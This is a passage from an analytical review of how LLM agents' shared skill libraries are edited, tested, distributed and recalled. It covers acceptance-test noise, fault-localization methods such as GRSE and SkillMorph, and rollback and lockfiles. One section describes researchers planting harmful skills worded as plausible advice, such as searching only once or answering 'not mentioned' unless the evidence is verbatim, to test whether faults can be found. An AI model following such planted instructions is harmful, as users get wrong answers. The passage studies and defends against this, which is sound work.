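| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 6 | 1 |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | 5 | 3 |

All four scores rose, but some of the increase can't have come from better skills. In five cases there was no new edit to test, so the system retested the existing skills. It accepted the unchanged skills in 2 of the 5 cases, and it accepted 6 of 19 real edits. The numbers are small, but since these rates are similar, the test results probably depend a lot on chance.

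The two approved retests changed nothing for users, but the reported scores rose the next day. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6%, which was more than a third of its total gain. The safety score had stayed at 24.0% through three nights of accepted edits, and its whole gain, to 32.0%, came after a night with no accepted edit.

The scores also never fall from one day to the next, because they describe the best set of skills so far. If the system keeps the highest measurement each time, luck can raise the scores but not lower them. The researchers could have measured this effect by having a second group repeat the tasks for six days with the original skills.

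A separate test gives better evidence that the edits can help. On three requests designed around common failures, the average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5% after one round of editing. The largest gain, from 28.3% to 100%, was on a request to save a report, for which the original skill lacked details such as the output path or format. The score on a request that involved working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

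### When the acceptance test is wrong

The researchers argue that the shared skills can't get worse over time because the system accepts only improvements. This would be true if the test always identified the better version. Suppose the current skill succeeds on 80% of tasks and a bad edit would lower this to 70%. If the system tries each version once on every test task, the worse version will sometimes score higher by luck.

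| Number of test tasks | Chance that the worse version scores higher |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 4% |

With five test tasks, if the evolver proposed an edit this bad on each of five nights, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would get through.

More test tasks reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if none of them exposes the fault. For example, the day-first rule works on British statements, so testing it on more of them wouldn't reveal the error. In SkillClaw, an edit that wrongly passes goes to every user the next day. A later edit could undo the damage, but the evolver's three options don't include removing a skill or restoring an earlier version.

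### Which experience may change a skill

*SkillsVote* sets stricter conditions for an edit. After each task, the system divides the record into subtasks and identifies what caused each result, such as the skill, the agent's own exploration or a problem in the environment. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can lead to a change. The system combines discoveries that support the same change, then makes the smallest edit they justify or creates a new skill.

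The system can use failures for diagnosis, but it can't edit a skill on the basis of a failure alone. A faulty skill therefore stays as it is until an agent succeeds in spite of it. If an agent noticed that 03/25/2026 can't be a day-first date, ignored the day-first rule and got the right totals, the system could use that success to correct bank-csv-import. If agents always followed the rule, the system would have no such success to use.

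The researchers started with an empty library and let it grow as three models worked through two coding benchmarks. Scores rose by 0.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 1.2 to 2.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are small, with the lowest equal to four runs out of 445. But a simpler method, which turned finished runs into skills without identifying what caused their results, lowered the score in three of the six comparisons.

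Even the stricter method lowered scores on difficult tasks. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 40.7% without skills to 34.0% with them, and GPT-5.5 fell from 72.1% to 70.0%. This is partly because agents see skills that don't fit the task. In one test on the hard tasks, agents given the library directly gained 3.3 points on some tasks and lost 6.7 on others. When a separate agent first chose a few relevant skills, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points, which eliminated the net loss but left much of the harm.

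A curated library of 10,000 public skills didn't reliably improve scores, even when an agent chose among them. It lowered GPT-5.5's score by 1.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

### A test with planted faults

Repairing a library automatically requires identifying which skill caused a failure. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, tested this by planting bad skills. In their two-agent team, the first agent searches a long conversation, and the second answers questions about it using what the first found.

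Each agent started with one helpful skill and two harmful or irrelevant ones worded as plausible advice. The first agent had a harmful skill with instructions to search only once, with one keyword, and to keep only results from the latest session. The second agent had a skill with instructions to reply "not mentioned" unless the evidence contained the answer word for word. An irrelevant skill covered how to solve equations.

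The researchers' method, GRSE, runs each training question four times with the same skills. It compares each run's score *r* with the average of the four, *r̄*, and their standard deviation, *σ*:

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / *σ*

If two runs score 1 and two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good runs get *A* = 1 and the bad ones *A* = −1. A language model called the critic then compares the four runs to find what the agents did differently. All four runs have the same skills, so the presence of a skill can't explain the difference in scores. For example, the critic found runs in which the second agent had the right evidence but followed the word-for-word rule and replied "not mentioned". It marked this rule as harmful on seven questions.

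The comparison method, MASkills, scores each run separately, so a harmful skill can get credit for successes that happened despite it. Its rating of the word-for-word rule rose from 0.04 to 0.12 over three rounds. GRSE rated the rule −0.19 after the first round and removed it in the third.

After five rounds, the researchers tested both libraries on 453 new questions and scored the answers out of 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answers.

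| Skills in the library | Score | Replies such as "not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and planted bad skills | 60.6 | 9.7% |
| Helpful skills only | 66.7 | 4.2% |
| After GRSE | 66.9 | 4.6% |
| After MASkills | 58.4 | 7.9% |

GRSE returned to the score achieved with the helpful skills alone, while MASkills ended with a lower score than it started with. MASkills had merged the first agent's helpful, harmful and irrelevant skills into one new search procedure. When a question asked for the name of John's cousin's dog, the first agent found the message that introduced the dog but not the reply that named it, and the second agent answered "not mentioned". GRSE had also merged the harmful search rule with the helpful one, but the merged rule kept the step of reading the next message, and the team correctly answered "Luna".

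Both methods checked their edits on a separate set of questions, but the bad merges passed this check. An edit failed only if it lowered the score by more than two points, so small losses from several edits could also add up.

The researchers ran each method only once in this test. In their main experiments, GRSE's score on the same type of question had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, so luck could explain part of its 6.3-point recovery. The ratings of individual skills are more convincing. GRSE rated all five helpful or harmful skills in the right direction, while MASkills did so for three. But the helpful skills came from an earlier GRSE run, which may have given GRSE an advantage.

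GRSE might also have trouble with the day-first rule. If the agent followed the rule in all four runs on an American statement, all four totals would be wrong and *A* would be zero for each. The critic would still read the runs, but it would have no successful run to compare them with. It would also need evidence that the totals were wrong, which is easy to get with a benchmark but harder with a customer's bank statement.

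### One edit can affect many tasks

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) tracks a skill library for agents that operate desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. In each of 35 rounds, the agent attempted the same 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, and a model could then create, edit or delete skills. The library ended up with 27 skills.

In 43.3% of fetches, the agent retrieved a skill that had come from a different task. An edit made because one task failed can therefore reach an agent working on another task. The logs don't show whether the skills from other tasks helped.

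Edits had to pass checks such as format, name and size, but the system didn't test them before accepting them. The agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds at one task, making an image's background transparent. The system kept rewriting a skill from this task, gimp-add-alpha-channel, without solving the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unable to carry out the steps in GIMP, in which case better instructions would not have been enough. Any other task that used the skill would also have received the rewrites.

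The system stores every change as a git commit, so a person could restore an older version, but it has no automatic rollback. Agents with a library scored higher on average in all four programs tested, by 5.7 to 18.6 points, but the researchers ran each condition only once per program. In the word processor LibreOffice Writer, where the difference was 11.8 points, the group that later received skills was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any.

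### Six edits that a development team accepted

The closest thing to a field result comes from Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*. Their system, SkillMorph, runs each task several times and looks for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. In simplified form, an action's suspicion score is:

*s* = *N*⁻ / √(*F* × (*N*⁻ + *N*⁺))

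Here *F* is the number of failed runs, and *N*⁻ and *N*⁺ are the numbers of failed and successful runs with the action. An action in 4 of 5 failed runs and 1 successful run scores 0.80, while a routine action in all 5 failed runs and 10 successful ones scores 0.58. A language model then looks for skill passages that may have led to the most suspicious actions and proposes edits to those passages.

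The researchers tested this on the 49 skills of SWE-Skills-Bench, using half of the tasks for each skill to improve it and the other half to test it. The success rate on the test tasks rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. Both halves came from the same software projects, so some edits may have recorded facts about those projects. Such edits would help a team working on the same project more than someone who downloads the skill for another.

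Ge and colleagues also used SkillMorph with a team that develops low-level code for AI calculations. The team accepted six pull requests (proposed changes). The developers evidently considered the edits worth keeping, but acceptance doesn't measure how well agents performed afterwards.

### Three ways to distribute a correction

Even a good correction helps only the users who receive it.

| How users get the skill | When an edit reaches them |
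|---|---|
| Independent copy | When they copy the new text themselves |
| Pinned version | When they choose a newer version |
| Self-updating reference | At the next automatic update |

The same is true of an edit that introduces a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people use a sound skill, and its author publishes a bad edit and corrects it three days later. With self-updating references, all 1,000 users have the mistake for those three days. With independent copies, if the follow rate is the 20.9% that Seddik measured, only 209 users get the mistake. But if each of them has the same 20.9% chance of taking the correction, about 44 will take it and 165 will keep the mistake.

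If we count one user with the faulty skill for one day as a user-day, self-updating references cause 3,000 user-days in total. Copies cause 627 in the first three days and 165 more each day after that, so they overtake self-updating references after about two more weeks. If the author needed 30 days to notice the mistake, copies would take almost five more months to overtake them. Slow distribution therefore has a larger advantage when a mistake is hard to notice.

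This calculation assumes that users take edits immediately and decide about each one separately. People who took the first edit are probably more likely to take the second. If all 209 did, none would keep the mistake, and the copies would do better.

Like copying a skill, pinning it to one version keeps edits from arriving unnoticed, but pinning also records which version the user has. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that lists each installed skill with its version and a hash, a short code calculated from the skill's contents that changes if anyone edits them. A tool could use this record to alert users when their version is out of date or has a known fault.

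Users can pin a version of a skill more easily if the marketplace lists the available versions. Of the four marketplaces in *Inside the Skill Market*, only ClawHub provides version information.

Li et al. recommend that a user's decision to trust a skill apply only to its exact contents at installation, so an agent would need new approval after any edit. This would stop a bad update from taking effect unnoticed, but it would delay every correction until the user responded. A good compromise might be to show the user the changed lines with a reason, such as "American statements put the month first".

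### Staged release, rollback and recall

A library can limit the damage from a bad edit by first sending it to a small group of users. This works only if somebody in the group notices the problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users get a faulty version of the bank skill first. If 30% of them have American statements, and 2% of those affected notice the wrong totals and report them, the chance of at least one report is:

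1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.02)^50 = 26%

The library would have to send the edit to about 500 users, half of the total, to have a 95% chance of getting a report. If the edit caused a visible error for everyone and one in five users reported it, 50 users would almost certainly be enough. Staged release is therefore much better at catching crashes than mistakes that are easy to miss. For the bank skill, running the new version on a few American statements with known totals would be faster and more reliable than staged release.

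Once someone finds a mistake in a skill, the library needs a way to restore an earlier version. Zhou and colleagues describe Memento-Skills, a system that tests a rewritten skill before keeping it and can return to the earlier version. Rollback is harder when later edits build on the faulty one or when the library has merged several skills, because restoring the older text may then remove good changes too. Rollback also doesn't correct the monthly totals that users have already calculated, so they would need to know which dates and files were affected.

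A rollback in the library doesn't change copies outside it. Jia and colleagues note that Vercel's command-line tool can update and remove installed skills, which helps users who know that a skill is faulty. A recall would have to tell the others. The registry could contact everyone who installed the skill if it knew who they were, or each harness could check a public list of withdrawn versions before loading a skill. The second approach wouldn't require a list of users, but each installed skill would need a record of its source and version, which most copies lack.

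*SkillWiki* (2026) took one example, a piece of documentation for programmers, through every stage of a skill's life, from production and release to repair, deprecation (marking it as no longer recommended) and archiving. This shows that a library can keep track of a withdrawn skill, though the researchers haven't tested the system with tens of thousands of skills. Nobody seems to have published a trial of a recall that reached installed copies, so it is unclear how many users would receive a warning or act on it.

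A recall must also work with tamper protections. Under the lockfile proposal, an installer treats a skill that doesn't match its recorded hash as a sign of tampering or a corrupted record. If a registry replaced the faulty text under the same version number, a user who reinstalled from the old lockfile would get a warning about the corrected skill. The registry would instead have to publish the correction as a new version and mark the old one as withdrawn.
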